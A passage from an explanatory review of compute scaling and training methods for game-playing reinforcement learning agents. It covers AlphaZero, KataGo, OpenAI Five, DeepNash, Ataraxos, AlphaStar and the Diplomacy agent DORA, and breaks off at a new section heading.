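An exponent gives the rate at which extra compute improves play, but not how much compute an agent needs to reach a given standard. Jones's formula has the same slope of 510 on every board, but each larger board needs 7 times as much compute as the one before. The equal exponents for Connect Four and Pentago are therefore good evidence that more moves don't make extra compute less effective, but the game with more moves may still need more compute to reach the same standard.

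*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) found that agents for Checkers and Oware improved with network size up to a point and then became worse. A large action set can't be the reason in Oware, where players move seeds between pits and have at most six moves per turn. In both games, players remove pieces until few or none are left, so many different games end in the same small set of positions. Those positions come up very often in training, although they matter little because a simple search can solve them. The largest Oware networks learned them well but became worse at the openings, some of which they had learned earlier and then forgot. Neumann and Gros propose that the networks retain the final positions because the correct values of those positions hardly change during training, while the values of opening positions keep shifting as the agent improves. The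 evidence for this explanation is weaker in Checkers, where the pattern is harder to see. Different training settings also produced stronger Oware agents, so the decline doesn't mean the agents had reached the highest skill possible in the game.

DeepMind's own comparison covers much harder games. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues trained AlphaZero on chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. They gave it the rules but no human games, and trained a network from scratch for each game. Each run used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to play games and 64 newer ones to update the network.

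| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the network can express | 4,672 | 11,259 | 362 |
| Training steps | 700,000 | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| Self-play games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Search time per move in training | 40 ms | 80 ms | 200 ms |
| Program used for comparison | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Lee |
| Steps before AlphaZero overtook it | 300,000 | 110,000 | 165,000 |

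The number of moves the network can output doesn't predict how long learning took. Shogi has the largest output but needed the fewest training steps to overtake the comparison program. Go has the smallest output but the most legal moves in a typical position, and it took the most hours. Silver and colleagues attribute these time differences largely to board size and game length. On the same hardware, a training game of Go took about eight times as long as one of chess.

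The number of possible positions is also a poor guide to how much training a game needs. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts it at 10^47 for chess and 10^71 for shogi, yet AlphaZero passed the shogi program Elmo in well under half the training steps it needed to pass the chess program Stockfish. This comparison depends on how strong the two programs were, and Stockfish may have been closer to perfect play. After full training, AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72 of 100 games against Stockfish, and won 90 and lost 8 of 100 against Elmo.

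Very little of the algorithm had to change between games. Silver and colleagues used the same settings except for the noise that makes AlphaZero try unexpected moves, which they scaled to the typical number of legal moves. For chess and shogi, the network normally chooses a square to move from and a type of movement. When they replaced this scheme with a plain list of all moves, training was slightly slower but the final result was almost identical. But in all three games, AlphaZero has the exact rules and uses them to mask illegal moves and simulate what follows from each legal one.

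AlphaZero did not need to carry knowledge from one game to another. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) presents KataGo, a Go program developed from AlphaZero's method that uses a single network for boards from 9×9 to 19×19 (81 to 361 points). This works because the network's layers apply the same weights at every point and also combine information from the whole board. Wu adjusts the exploration noise to the number of legal moves, as Silver and colleagues did between games.

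KataGo trains on a random mix of board sizes. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), only 35% of the games in the early training of its smaller networks were on the full 19×19 board. KataGo's success therefore doesn't show how well a network trained only on small boards would play on a large one.

Skill doesn't always carry over between board sizes, even when training includes both small and large boards, as KataGo's does. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained to find weaknesses in KataGo. The opponent wins by building a circular arrangement of stones that KataGo misjudges, but only on boards of 12×12 and larger.

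KataGo also suggests how much the method matters when the problem size stays the same. It surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, using about 1.4 GPU-years of computation, compared with about 74 for ELF. This roughly 50-fold saving is about as large as the increase in compute needed to go up two board sizes in Hex, at sevenfold per size. Part of the saving comes from better credit assignment. The only thing AlphaZero's network learns from a game's result is whether it won or lost, whereas KataGo's network also learns to predict who will own each point of the board at the end, so after a loss it can be trained on the particular region it misjudged.

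### Measuring progress without an opponent

Elo ratings need opponents, and many tasks have none. A game score is a poor substitute because equal gains in score may take very different amounts of learning. In StarPilot, a space shooter, an agent must learn to aim and dodge before it averages 5 or 10 points, but reaching 15 or 20 after that takes little extra skill.

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, solve this by measuring performance in units of compute. An agent's intrinsic performance is the least training compute that a network of any size in the same family needs to reach the same average score. If reaching an average of 20 points takes at least 10^15 operations, every agent that averages 20 points has an intrinsic performance of 10^15, even if its own training used more.

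Intrinsic performance I then follows a power law in the number of network parameters N and the number of interactions with the environment E:

I^(−β) = (N_c / N)^α_N + (E_c / E)^α_E.

The remaining symbols are positive constants for each environment. The first term on the right measures the shortfall from a network that is too small, and the second measures the shortfall from too little experience. More experience reduces only the second term, so a small network eventually stops improving.

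For a fixed compute budget, the formula gives the best division between a larger network and more experience. The best network size grows as a power of the budget. With an exponent of 0.5, for example, a budget 100 times larger should be used to train a network 10 times larger on 10 times as many interactions. Hilton and colleagues found exponents between about 0.4 and 0.8 across their environments. This range includes the value of about 0.5 for language models, and they leave open whether careful measurement would give 0.5 everywhere.

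Their environments included three games from Procgen, a collection of games with randomly generated levels, each in an easy and a hard mode. The exponents for the best network size were 0.46 (easy) and 0.43 (hard) in CoinRun, 0.65 and 0.54 in StarPilot, and 0.40 and 0.42 in FruitBot. The exponent is lower in hard mode in two games and slightly higher in the third, so difficulty has no clear effect. The exponents for a game's two modes tend to be closer to each other than to those of other games, probably because the modes look alike and much of what an agent learns in Procgen is how to interpret the images. Hilton and colleagues suggest that people call a mode easy when an agent can reach a near-perfect score with little compute, and that this doesn't affect how performance improves as compute increases.

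The small differences between these exponents deserve little weight. For each network, the researchers took results from different points of a single run instead of training it separately for each compute budget. This can distort the exponents. Some of the larger networks were also undertrained, and reinforcement learning scores vary a lot between runs.

Differences in the overall amount of training are too large to explain this way. Hilton and colleagues compared a one-against-one version of Dota 2 with a toy environment based on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The agent sees a digit, picks one of ten labels and immediately receives a reward of 1 if the label is correct or 0 if it is wrong. The exponents are similar, at 0.76 and 0.80, but a network of the same size has to train about 2,000 times longer on Dota 2 to use its compute efficiently. In comparable measurements on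 models that learn to predict data, small images needed only about 20 times as much training as text.

As with the Hex boards, the harder environment needs many times more compute, but the rate of improvement changes little. The number of actions is only one possible cause of the 2,000-fold difference. Dota 2 also has delayed rewards, hidden information and an opponent, and its agents used a different type of network from the agents in the MNIST test.

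### What a longer reward horizon costs

Delayed rewards are the cause that Hilton and colleagues tested separately. In the MNIST environment, a label affects only its own reward, and the next image is random whatever the agent does. The ideal reward horizon is therefore a single step. The researchers changed the learning algorithm so that it also gave each label credit for rewards on later images, with a discount factor of

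γ = 1 − 2/(*h* + 1),

and tried values of *h*, their measure of the horizon, from 1 to 256. At *h* = 1, γ is 0 and each label receives credit only for its own reward. At *h* = 256, γ is about 0.992 and the label's own reward is mixed with those of hundreds of later images. The task stays exactly the same while credit assignment becomes harder.

The rewards for later images are pure noise in the estimate of how good a label was. If the reward on each image has variance *v*, the discounted sum of the later rewards has variance

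(γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + …) × *v* = ¼ × (*h* + 1/*h* − 2) × *v*.

This is zero at *h* = 1 and about 63.5 × *v* at *h* = 256. For large *h* it grows in proportion to *h*. The update also contains noise that has nothing to do with the horizon, such as the random choice of images. An algorithm can cancel a given increase in noise by averaging over proportionally more data, so the number of interactions needed to reach a given accuracy should be roughly

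*a* + *b* × *h*,

a linear function with an intercept. Here *a* is the cost of learning the task itself and *b* the cost of each additional step of horizon. Both depend on the network and on the required accuracy.

With the made-up values *a* = 1,000,000 and *b* = 10,000, raising *h* from 1 to 10 increases the data requirement by only 9%, from 1.01 to 1.1 million interactions. Raising it from 1,000 to 10,000 increases the requirement about ninefold, from 11 to 101 million.

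The experiment largely confirmed the prediction. Hilton and colleagues counted the interactions that networks of different sizes needed to label 99% of the images correctly, and the counts closely followed a straight line. The fit was worse for short horizons and large networks. At the shortest horizons, the number of interactions even fell as *h* rose, which the researchers attributed to poorly chosen training settings.

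The MNIST test covers a modest range of reward horizons. Its longest is about 129 steps, while OpenAI Five's, measured the same way, is about 1,400 decisions.

The bigger limitation is that the steps are independent. In most environments, an early action changes later situations and may cause later rewards. MNIST also requires no exploration, because an agent that picks labels at random is right about 10% of the time and can learn from the start, unlike one that presses random buttons on the ten-stage lock. The linear growth therefore describes how much extra data noisy credit assignment requires when useful feedback is already plentiful. It is also unclear whether realistic tasks have horizons long enough for *b* × *h* to dominate. This matters to the biological anchors forecast of AI progress, which scales training data with an effective horizon length.

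### The cost of experience

These measurements count the compute used by the network but not by the environment. Hilton and colleagues include the environment by expressing the compute it uses per interaction as N_e, the size of a network that would take as much compute to run. Total compute is then proportional to (N + N_e) × E, where N is the size of the agent's network and E is the number of interactions. If N_e is 100,000, an agent with 10,000 parameters uses 110,000 units of compute per interaction, and an agent ten times larger uses 200,000, which is less than twice as much. The larger agent also usually needs fewer interactions to reach the same level. It is therefore usually inefficient to train a network from scratch that takes much less compute to run than its environment.

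A larger network reduces the need for experience only up to a point. Hilton and colleagues extrapolated their power law for the hard mode of StarPilot and found that an infinitely wide network would still need about half as many interactions as their largest real network to match its final score.

Even this ideal network would learn far more slowly than a person. It would need about 18 million interactions to average 20 points in StarPilot. A person playing at a reduced speed of three frames per second reaches that score after a few games, with roughly one ten-thousandth of the experience. For Dota 2, the researchers made a crude estimate that a person would need 50 to 500 hours of play to match an infinitely wide network after 5 billion interactions. By this estimate, the person needs 100 to 1,000 times less experience.

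Hilton and colleagues consider the StarPilot comparison unfair because the agent has to learn to recognise objects on the screen, which a person can already do. The Dota 2 comparison is somewhat fairer because the agent receives the game state as structured data, though a person still brings many intuitions that the agent lacks. All of these agents started from randomly initialised networks, and Hilton and colleagues expect the gap to be smaller for networks that have already learned useful representations from other data.

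## Learning from scratch: Dota 2 and Stratego

A search like AlphaZero's is hard to run in Dota 2, where each hero has thousands of possible actions, the agent decides 7.5 times a second and much of the map is hidden. OpenAI Five uses a randomly initialized network that learned through self-play to pick every action directly, without search.

### How OpenAI Five learned

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy the main building in each other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero. OpenAI Five runs five copies of one network, one per hero. At every decision, each copy receives about 16,000 numbers describing the game. An LSTM makes up 84% of the network's 159 million parameters. It carries information from one decision to the next, so the agent can act on things it no longer sees.

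Berner and colleagues ran the training games on 80,000 to 172,800 processors. Up to 1,536 graphics processors (GPUs) used the resulting data to compute PPO updates, each from a batch of 1 to 3 million timesteps. After every 32 updates, they published a new version of the network for use in the games.

Waiting for a full game to finish would have taken too long, so the machines running the games sent off their data every 256 timesteps, or about 34 seconds of play. Most of these fragments ended long before anyone had won, so the network also estimated the value of the situation at the end of each fragment. The algorithm used that estimate in place of the rest of the game. If a fight improved the estimate, the actions in it received credit immediately, even if the game lasted another half hour.

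OpenAI Five had trained for ten months and used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days of compute by the time it beat the world champions in April 2019. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, so the total is about 6.7 × 10^22 operations. This counts only the updates to the network, which made up roughly 30% of the training cost. Running the network during games made up about another 30%, running the games themselves 30%, and overheads the remaining 10%.

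Both the game and the agent's design changed during those ten months. The researchers used a procedure they call surgery more than twenty times to transfer the trained network to a new version instead of restarting training. They then trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final environment and settings. Training Rerun took two months and 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days of compute, about a fifth of what OpenAI Five used. Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

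Rerun better shows what it takes to learn Dota 2 once everything is ready, but the first run is a better guide to what a new environment requires, because Rerun depended on settings that the researchers had found along the way. Even with those settings, Rerun needed about 1.7 trillion timesteps of experience, or more than 7,000 years of play. That total comes from about 54,000 versions of the network, with 32 updates per version and 983,040 timesteps per update.

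### What larger batches and fresher data achieved

Berner and colleagues tested several of their choices in smaller runs that covered roughly the first week of training. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating similar to Elo. Random play scores 0, a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games, and the version that beat the champions scored 254. The tests compared how quickly agents reached ratings of up to 175, so they provide little evidence about the later stages of training.

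With a batch size eight times larger, the size used for Rerun, the agent reached a rating of 175 in about 40% as many updates but needed about 3.2 times as much experience in total. Larger batches therefore saved time but used more compute to reach the same skill. The speedup was greater at higher ratings, and the researchers didn't adjust the learning rate for each batch size, so the trade-off may be better in a full run.

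The age of the training data affected learning more than expected. Data about eight policy versions old, a delay of only a few minutes in a run lasting months, slowed learning considerably. A policy gradient estimates how to improve the policy that produced the data, so the estimate becomes less accurate once the policy has changed.

Reusing data also hurt learning. When the agent trained on each piece of data two or three times, learning took about twice as long. When it trained on each piece about six times on average, it seemed to stop improving below a rating of 75, while a simple hand-written program scored about 105. The researchers had increased reuse by running fewer games, so these agents also saw less variety. Still, the result is a problem for slow or expensive environments, since an algorithm like this can't make up for a shortage of new experience by training more on old experience.

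The test of longer reward horizons was more encouraging. A longer horizon only added noise in the MNIST experiment, but it can help in Dota 2, where actions have long-term consequences. The researchers took a skilled agent trained with a three-minute horizon and continued its training with longer ones. Its win rate against the original agent kept rising as the horizon grew, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes, or 2,700 to 5,400 decisions), although the gains became smaller. PPO can therefore assign credit over thousands of decisions, at least for an agent that already plays well. Twelve minutes is still only about a quarter of a typical game.

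Another test increased the number of heroes from 17 to 80. This raised the number of ways to choose two teams of five from about 4.9 million to about 4 × 10^14, an 85 million-fold increase, but early training still ran at about 0.8 times the original speed. Berner and colleagues describe this as 20% more training time, though a factor of 0.8 implies 25%. Most of what the agent learned with one hero evidently helped with others. However, every test game used the same five heroes. An agent trained on 80 had less practice with those five, which makes the small slowdown more impressive, but the test doesn't measure how well it played the other 75.

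### A simplified game

Besides restricting the heroes to 17, the researchers removed items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written rules determined which items to buy and keep ready, which abilities to improve and how to move the courier that delivers items. The agent received game data as numbers because producing images for every training game would have multiplied the compute required. The researchers used human games only as a source of statistics for varying the items that heroes bought in training.

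The shaped reward also contained human knowledge, because Berner and colleagues chose its components at the start of the project from their own familiarity with the game. They consider the shaped reward important for success. In a small test, they rewarded an agent only for winning and extended its reward horizon to an hour. It learned much more slowly but reached a rating of 155, enough to beat the hand-written program consistently. They did not continue this run to see whether it would reach the champions' level.

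The researchers gradually moved actions from the hand-written rules to the network, and this caused problems that a count of actions doesn't capture. The agent sometimes learned very quickly never to use a new action, so it never discovered the few situations where the action helped. "Buyback", which lets a player pay to revive a dead hero, caused the opposite problem. The agent used it badly at first, and so did its teammates and opponents, which were copies of it. The agent then adapted its whole strategy to games full of bad buybacks, and its overall skill fell. The researchers solved this by allowing the new action in a few training games at first and slowly extending it to all of them.

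In the simplified game, OpenAI Five beat the champions, Team OG, by two games to none. Anyone could then play against it online for four days in April 2019, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Human teams abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, often because they were losing, but excluding those games, it still won 99.0%. Although the public had only four days to look for weaknesses, many teams tried and only 29 beat it, in 42 games altogether.

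### Hidden pieces in Stratego

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. Players see where the opposing pieces stand but not what they are. When two pieces meet, both players reveal them, and the weaker one leaves the board. DeepMind's DeepNash and a later system, Ataraxos, both learned the game by self-play, without human games. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, and *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos.

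DeepNash's output format allows 3,600 moves per turn, most of them illegal in any given position. Ataraxos's training games averaged about 1,300 moves. Both numbers are far lower than Dota 2's, yet a program beat Dota 2's champions six years before one beat the best Stratego player. The main obstacle in Stratego is hidden information. A player can set up the pieces in more than 10^33 ways, whereas Texas hold 'em has only 1,326 possible hands for each player. The strongest poker programs use methods that need more computation as the number of possibilities grows, which makes them impractical for Stratego.

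Hidden information also changes what counts as a good move. Suppose a player advances an unknown piece towards a strong enemy piece. The opponent should always retreat if the player does this only with even stronger pieces, but should attack if the player often bluffs with weak ones. The value of the move therefore depends on how often the player would have made it with other pieces.

A good strategy has to randomize its choices in the right proportions. The usual target is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Ordinary self-play often fails to reach one and instead cycles among strategies that beat one another.

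DeepNash prevents this by changing the reward. For each action *a*, it subtracts

η × log(π(a) / π_ref(a)),

where π(a) is the probability that the agent gives to the action, π_ref(a) the probability under an older reference policy, and η a constant, set to 0.2. If the reference policy plays an action half the time and the agent plays it 90% of the time, each use costs 0.2 × log(1.8), or about 0.12. The same term for the opponent's action has the opposite sign, so the game remains zero-sum. The penalty discourages large swings, and learning settles down. The result then becomes the new reference policy, and the process repeats. In its exact form, this procedure provably converges to a Nash equilibrium; DeepNash approximates it with a neural network.

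Each move in Stratego involves two decisions, which piece to move and where, each with at most 100 options. The large number of possible moves therefore caused little difficulty. DeepNash doesn't search, but during matches some hand-written rules remove unlikely moves and obvious mistakes from its policy.

DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon in 2022 and came third in its rankings. Sokota and colleagues, who were presenting a rival system, argue that this overstates DeepNash's strength, because most top players had left the site and its opponents didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. Results from the 2023 world championship support their argument. DeepNash won 19 demonstration games there and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players it faced beat it.

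### The same game at a fraction of the cost

Ataraxos also keeps self-play stable by penalising departures from a reference policy, but it starts with a strong penalty and large updates, then reduces both during training. Sokota and colleagues found that reducing the penalty too slowly held back the agent's skill, while reducing it too quickly made its play predictable and easy to exploit. Ataraxos also trains only on the roughly one quarter of moves with a large estimated advantage, positive or negative. This made each round of training 2.5 times faster and, for reasons the researchers don't fully understand, reduced the number of games needed.

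During a match, Ataraxos also runs a search before each move. A second network, trained on self-play games, predicts what the opponent's hidden pieces might be. For each possible move, the program plays out continuations up to 40 moves long from many such predictions and averages the estimated results. It then slightly adjusts its policy and draws a move from the adjusted version. This takes about 1.3 seconds per move.

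The search raised Ataraxos's rating from 2,095 to 2,218 Elo, which corresponds to an expected score of about 67% against the version without search. When the researchers removed the limit on how far the search could depart from the trained policy, the rating fell to 1,733, far below the 2,095 it had without search. The unlimited search had exploited quirks of Ataraxos's play that other opponents don't share.

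Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer received a bonus for every win or draw. He had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew the program would not adapt to him. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the 2025 world championship.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Training hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes for 2 to 3 months | 16 H100 GPUs for a week, plus 4 for four days |
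| Estimated cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 |
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Training examples | 5 to 10 trillion | 50 billion |
| Search during matches | No | Yes |
| Results against strong players | 19 wins, 9 losses | 15 wins, 4 draws, 1 loss |

All the figures in the table come from Sokota and colleagues. The estimate of DeepNash's training time, and therefore of its cost, is based on what one of its developers remembers. The two programs have never played each other, because DeepNash's code no longer works.

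The cost fell by a factor of roughly 400 to 600, mostly because Ataraxos needed 100 to 200 times fewer training examples. The remaining factor of about 2 to 6 comes partly from newer chips and a custom simulator that performs millions of game updates per second. Better algorithms reduced the cost far more than cheaper computation did, and they also produced a stronger player. KataGo's roughly 50-fold saving in Go was similar. The amount of compute the first strong system uses can therefore be a very poor estimate of how much a game requires.

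Scale still matters. Ataraxos ended up much weaker when it was trained with the same algorithm but not across many GPUs. It also relies on a different kind of human knowledge. Its inputs record, for example, whether a piece has threatened, avoided or protected another. The project began after DeepNash had shown that self-play could reach expert level, so its final training cost excludes much of the research behind the result.

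### Which other games the method can solve

The hypothesis of Berner and colleagues covers continuous two-sided contests that can run in hundreds of thousands of parallel copies. Stratego is turn-based, so it isn't strictly covered, but it tests whether the approach carries over to a very different game. Perolat and colleagues doubted that it would, arguing that earlier projects had stabilised self-play with past opponents, shaped rewards or human data, and that these techniques are hard to tune and don't transfer easily to new games.

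Ataraxos partly answers this objection. It succeeded with standard policy gradient tools, including the clipped updates that PPO introduced, and a reward for the result alone. It ran only about 25,000 games at a time. But it needed a carefully designed training schedule, so its success doesn't show that the Dota 2 method would have worked unchanged with more compute.

Generals.io, a real-time strategy game with hidden information and a very large action space, is a closer test. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent by plain policy gradient self-play, with rewards only for winning or losing. Their simulator can produce over 40 million frames per second on a single GPU. After seven days of training on four GPUs, the agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. In this game, at least, self-play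 worked without a shaped reward and with far less hardware than OpenAI used.

These results make the hypothesis more plausible, but it is too vague to confirm. It sets no limit on compute, so a supporter could blame any failure on too little training. It also doesn't define "solve", and beating the best available humans is a lower standard than having no weaknesses, as the attacks on KataGo showed. Successful projects are also more likely to be published than failed ones.

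Having two opposing sides matters because an agent that plays against an equally strong copy of itself wins about half its decisive games, whether it is a beginner or an expert. Even a reward given only at the end therefore distinguishes better play from worse throughout training. Partial credit can also provide this signal without competition. Sokota and colleagues used the same techniques to set new records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game where the score rises with each card the team plays correctly and beginners can earn a few points. In a task with no opponent and no partial credit, an untrained agent may be as stuck as one that presses random buttons on the ten-stage lock, however many copies of the environment run in parallel.

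## Human data as a guide to which actions to try: StarCraft II and Diplomacy

Self-play rewards an agent for playing slightly better than before, but some plans work only when the agent carries out nearly every part well. Many plans in the strategy game StarCraft II are like this. Two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other's buildings in real time. A game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. Aircraft might make it stronger, but only after it has built the right buildings and learned to control the aircraft in battle. Until then, every attempt wastes resources and loses games, so the learning algorithm makes such attempts rarer. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the announcement of the finished system, an agent without prior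 knowledge has almost no chance of developing successful strategies, even with strong self-play.

AlphaStar therefore began by imitating human games. For Diplomacy, researchers at Facebook (now Meta) built similar agents with and without human data, which makes it easier to see what the human games contribute.

### How AlphaStar chooses an action

AlphaStar's network chooses the parts of each action one after another, like the orders in Diplomacy. The parts are the action type (one of several hundred, such as move, attack, or build a certain building), the units that carry it out, a target, and how long to wait before the next observation of the game. The target is either a unit or a point on a 256 × 256 grid.

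AlphaStar selects units with a pointer network, which picks them one by one from the list of units present. Twenty units can form about a million different groups, but for each pick the network scores only the individual units on the list. In tests with agents trained only to imitate humans, adding the pointer network raised the win rate against the game's built-in "elite" bot from 7% to 36%. Better processing of the unit list and the map then raised it to 87%.

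Actions with several parts also complicate learning from games played by a slightly older policy. The usual correction gives an old action less weight if the current policy is less likely to choose it, and these weights multiply across parts and successive actions. If an action has three parts and the current policy is 10% less likely to choose each of them, the whole action has a weight of 0.9³, or 0.73, and a series of ten such actions has a weight of 0.04. Vinyals and colleagues corrected the action type, the delay and the remaining parts separately, so in this example each part would keep a weight of 0.35 after ten actions.

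Training the value estimates without this correction raised the average win rate against a fixed set of opponents from 49% to 73%. A new update rule raised it to 82%. Under this rule, an action receives credit for what happened afterwards only while the later actions turn out at least as well as expected. Once a later action turns out worse than expected, the algorithm uses the value estimate instead, so a later mistake doesn't count against an earlier good decision.

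### Human games before and during training

The imitation stage used 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. The network learned to predict each human action, then trained further on 16,000 games won by very strong players. The resulting agent already played better than 84% of ranked humans.

Reinforcement learning started from this policy, with a reward based on the game's result. Throughout training, AlphaStar was penalized for departing from the imitation policy. The penalty resembles DeepNash's, except that the reference policy comes from human data and stays fixed.

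In many training games, the researchers also picked a human strategy at random and gave AlphaStar extra reward for following it. Each strategy consisted of the first 20 buildings and units a player built, plus a record of what the player built during the whole game. An agent that was still bad with aircraft would therefore keep practising with them. According to DeepMind, training without such measures concentrates on the strategies that are easiest to improve, and the neglected ones look worse and worse.

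Imitation doesn't stop self-play from cycling through strategies that beat one another, so AlphaStar trained in a league of opponents. Three main agents, one for each of the game's playable races, learned to beat every opponent. They played mostly against current main agents and the past players that beat them most often. Three "main exploiters" looked for weaknesses in the main agents, and six "league exploiters" looked for those shared by the whole league. The exploiters could be poor all-round players, because their job was to expose weaknesses that the main agents then learned to fix. The program periodically reset exploiters to the imitation policy, so human data also helped to supply new kinds of opponents. The league trained for 44 days, with 32 TPUs for each of its 12 agents, and produced almost 900 saved players.

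### What happens without the human games

Vinyals and colleagues measured each use of human data in a smaller experiment with one map, one race and no exploiters.

| Use of human data | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from it | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies to follow | 1,540 |

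The rating formula differs from standard Elo, so the ratings are better judged against the game's own bots. A player that never acts is rated 0, the "very easy" bot 418 and the elite bot 603. Without human data, the agent rated below the very easy bot.

However, reinforcement learning that started from the imitation policy gained only 84 points over imitation alone, while adding the penalty gained another 380. Training can evidently lose much of the variety in a good prior policy unless something preserves it.

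The league mattered less than the human data. Adding both kinds of exploiters raised the rating from 1,540 to 1,824. Training by pure self-play gave a rating of 1,519, almost as high as training against the mixture of current and past opponents used for the table, but the self-play agent forgot how to beat some of its older versions. Its win rate against the past version it did worst against averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the agent trained against the mixture.

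The experiment shows that human data saved AlphaStar a great deal of training, but it doesn't show how much or rule out learning StarCraft II from scratch. Each run lasted 10 billion steps, roughly a twentieth of what one agent processed in the full league. For comparison, Rerun, the second Dota 2 agent, took 1.7 trillion timesteps even with a shaped reward.

### AlphaStar's rank and the dispute over speed

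The final AlphaStar won 61 of its 90 games on the official game server. It reached Grandmaster, the highest level, with all three races, and its ratings put it above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players on the European server. Vinyals and colleagues note that because its opponents didn't know whom they were facing, the games don't measure how easily someone could exploit AlphaStar in repeated play. Sokota and colleagues make the same objection to DeepNash's results.

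An earlier version had beaten two professionals 5–0 each in December 2018. Many observers thought it won because it controlled its units faster and more precisely than any human could. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, considers this explanation mostly correct, although he finds the comparison harder than it looks. Unlike human players, this version also didn't have to move a camera around the map. Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, wrote online that the main reason was computational, because camera movements double or triple the number of actions in a game. A prototype that did have to move a camera lost a follow-up game to one of the professionals.

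For the published version, DeepMind added a camera and limited the agent to 22 actions in any five seconds. Its peak speeds were well below those of its human opponents. The professional player Dario Wünsch judged the conditions fair, but he was on the team and was an author of the paper.

The dispute matters because superior control could win games without good strategy, and AlphaStar's rank would then be weaker evidence of how well it searched a huge set of plans. Further tests suggest that raw speed wasn't decisive. Halving the action limit lowered the rating only from 1,540 to 1,536. Doubling it lowered the rating to 1,411, possibly because the agent then focused on fine control instead of learning varied strategies. AlphaStar may still have benefited from its precision, since a computer can carry out each of its 22 actions exactly as intended.

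### Diplomacy without human games

DORA, the agent that Bakhtin and colleagues trained without human data, searches for good actions itself. Because Diplomacy players give their orders simultaneously, DORA aims for a Nash equilibrium on each turn.

A proposal network first draws 250 complete sets of orders for each player and keeps the 50 most likely. In the two-player game, this leaves 2,500 combinations. The program simulates these combinations, and a value network estimates how good each resulting position is. An algorithm called regret matching then adjusts the probability of each player choosing each set of orders over many rounds, favouring orders that would have done better against the opponent's choices so far. This gives an approximate equilibrium, from which DORA usually draws its orders. The value network then trains to predict the equilibrium's value, and the proposal network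 trains to predict its probabilities.

This procedure can't discover an action that the proposal network never suggests. An early version of DORA played France against a human in a position that was good for France unless Austria chose one of two exact sets of orders. Austria had more than 4 million valid sets, and DORA hadn't evaluated either of those two, though human players spotted them quickly.

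Double-oracle search addresses this problem. The original version computes an equilibrium over a few actions, finds the best reply among all possible actions, adds it to the list and repeats. DORA can't check millions of replies, so during training it checks about 1,000. To generate them, it takes a likely action from the current equilibrium, picks a place on the map and randomly changes the orders of the player's units near that place. DORA adds the best result to the candidates if it improves the expected score by enough. If the new equilibrium uses that action, the proposal network is trained to suggest it in future. The final DORA agent proposes the crucial Austrian orders without any extra search.

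In tests on the two-player game, an agent trained without double-oracle search had an Elo rating of 927. Searching among random legal orders raised it to 956, and changing nearby orders raised it to 1,023. The full 96-point gain corresponds to an expected score of about 63% against the agent trained without the search. The search contributed less than the network design, which added 225 points in a separate test.

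DORA beat top human players in a game with an enormous number of possible actions, without human data or a shaped reward. It trained for about a week on 192 GPUs, then played 26 two-player games, as France or Austria, against five leading players, including the top-ranked one. The humans could practise against it as often as they liked beforehand. DORA scored 87%, or 78% after a statistical adjustment for luck, and won all 13 of its games as Austria. It still had weaknesses, and an agent trained specifically to exploit it won about 90% of their games.

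### Seven players and incompatible conventions

Standard Diplomacy has seven players, who need temporary allies to make progress. In the "no-press" version used here, they can't talk, so they have to coordinate through their moves. If two players attack a third, for example, one unit must attack while another supports it, and the support order must match the attack exactly. It may not matter which unit does which, as long as both players expect the same thing.

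Bakhtin and colleagues tested a seven-player version of DORA in games with SearchBot, an earlier program that had learned from human games. Each player's score is its share of the total, so seven equally good players average 14.3%. A single DORA scored 11.0% against six SearchBots, while a single SearchBot scored 1.1% against six DORAs. Both programs scored below 14.3% when alone, although a program that was simply stronger should have scored above it. This suggests that their ways of playing were incompatible.

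Results from two DORA agents trained with the same method and rules but different random seeds were even clearer evidence. When each agent played alone against six copies of the other, one scored 7.5% and the second scored 3.2%, apparently because they had settled on different conventions.

This doesn't happen in the two-player game because one side's gain is the other's loss. All equilibria of such a game have the same value, and an agent that plays one is guaranteed at least that value on average, whatever its opponent does. Games that involve cooperation offer no such guarantee. Even with unlimited computing power, self-play may produce a convention that humans don't use, just as two agents that invent a language together are very unlikely to invent English.

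But conventions may not explain all of DORA's difficulties. To save computation, the seven-player version used a smaller network and trained for a time without double-oracle search. When the researchers added the search late in one agent's training, its score against six SearchBots rose from 3.5% to 8.0%, so some agents were still missing useful actions.

### Staying close to human play

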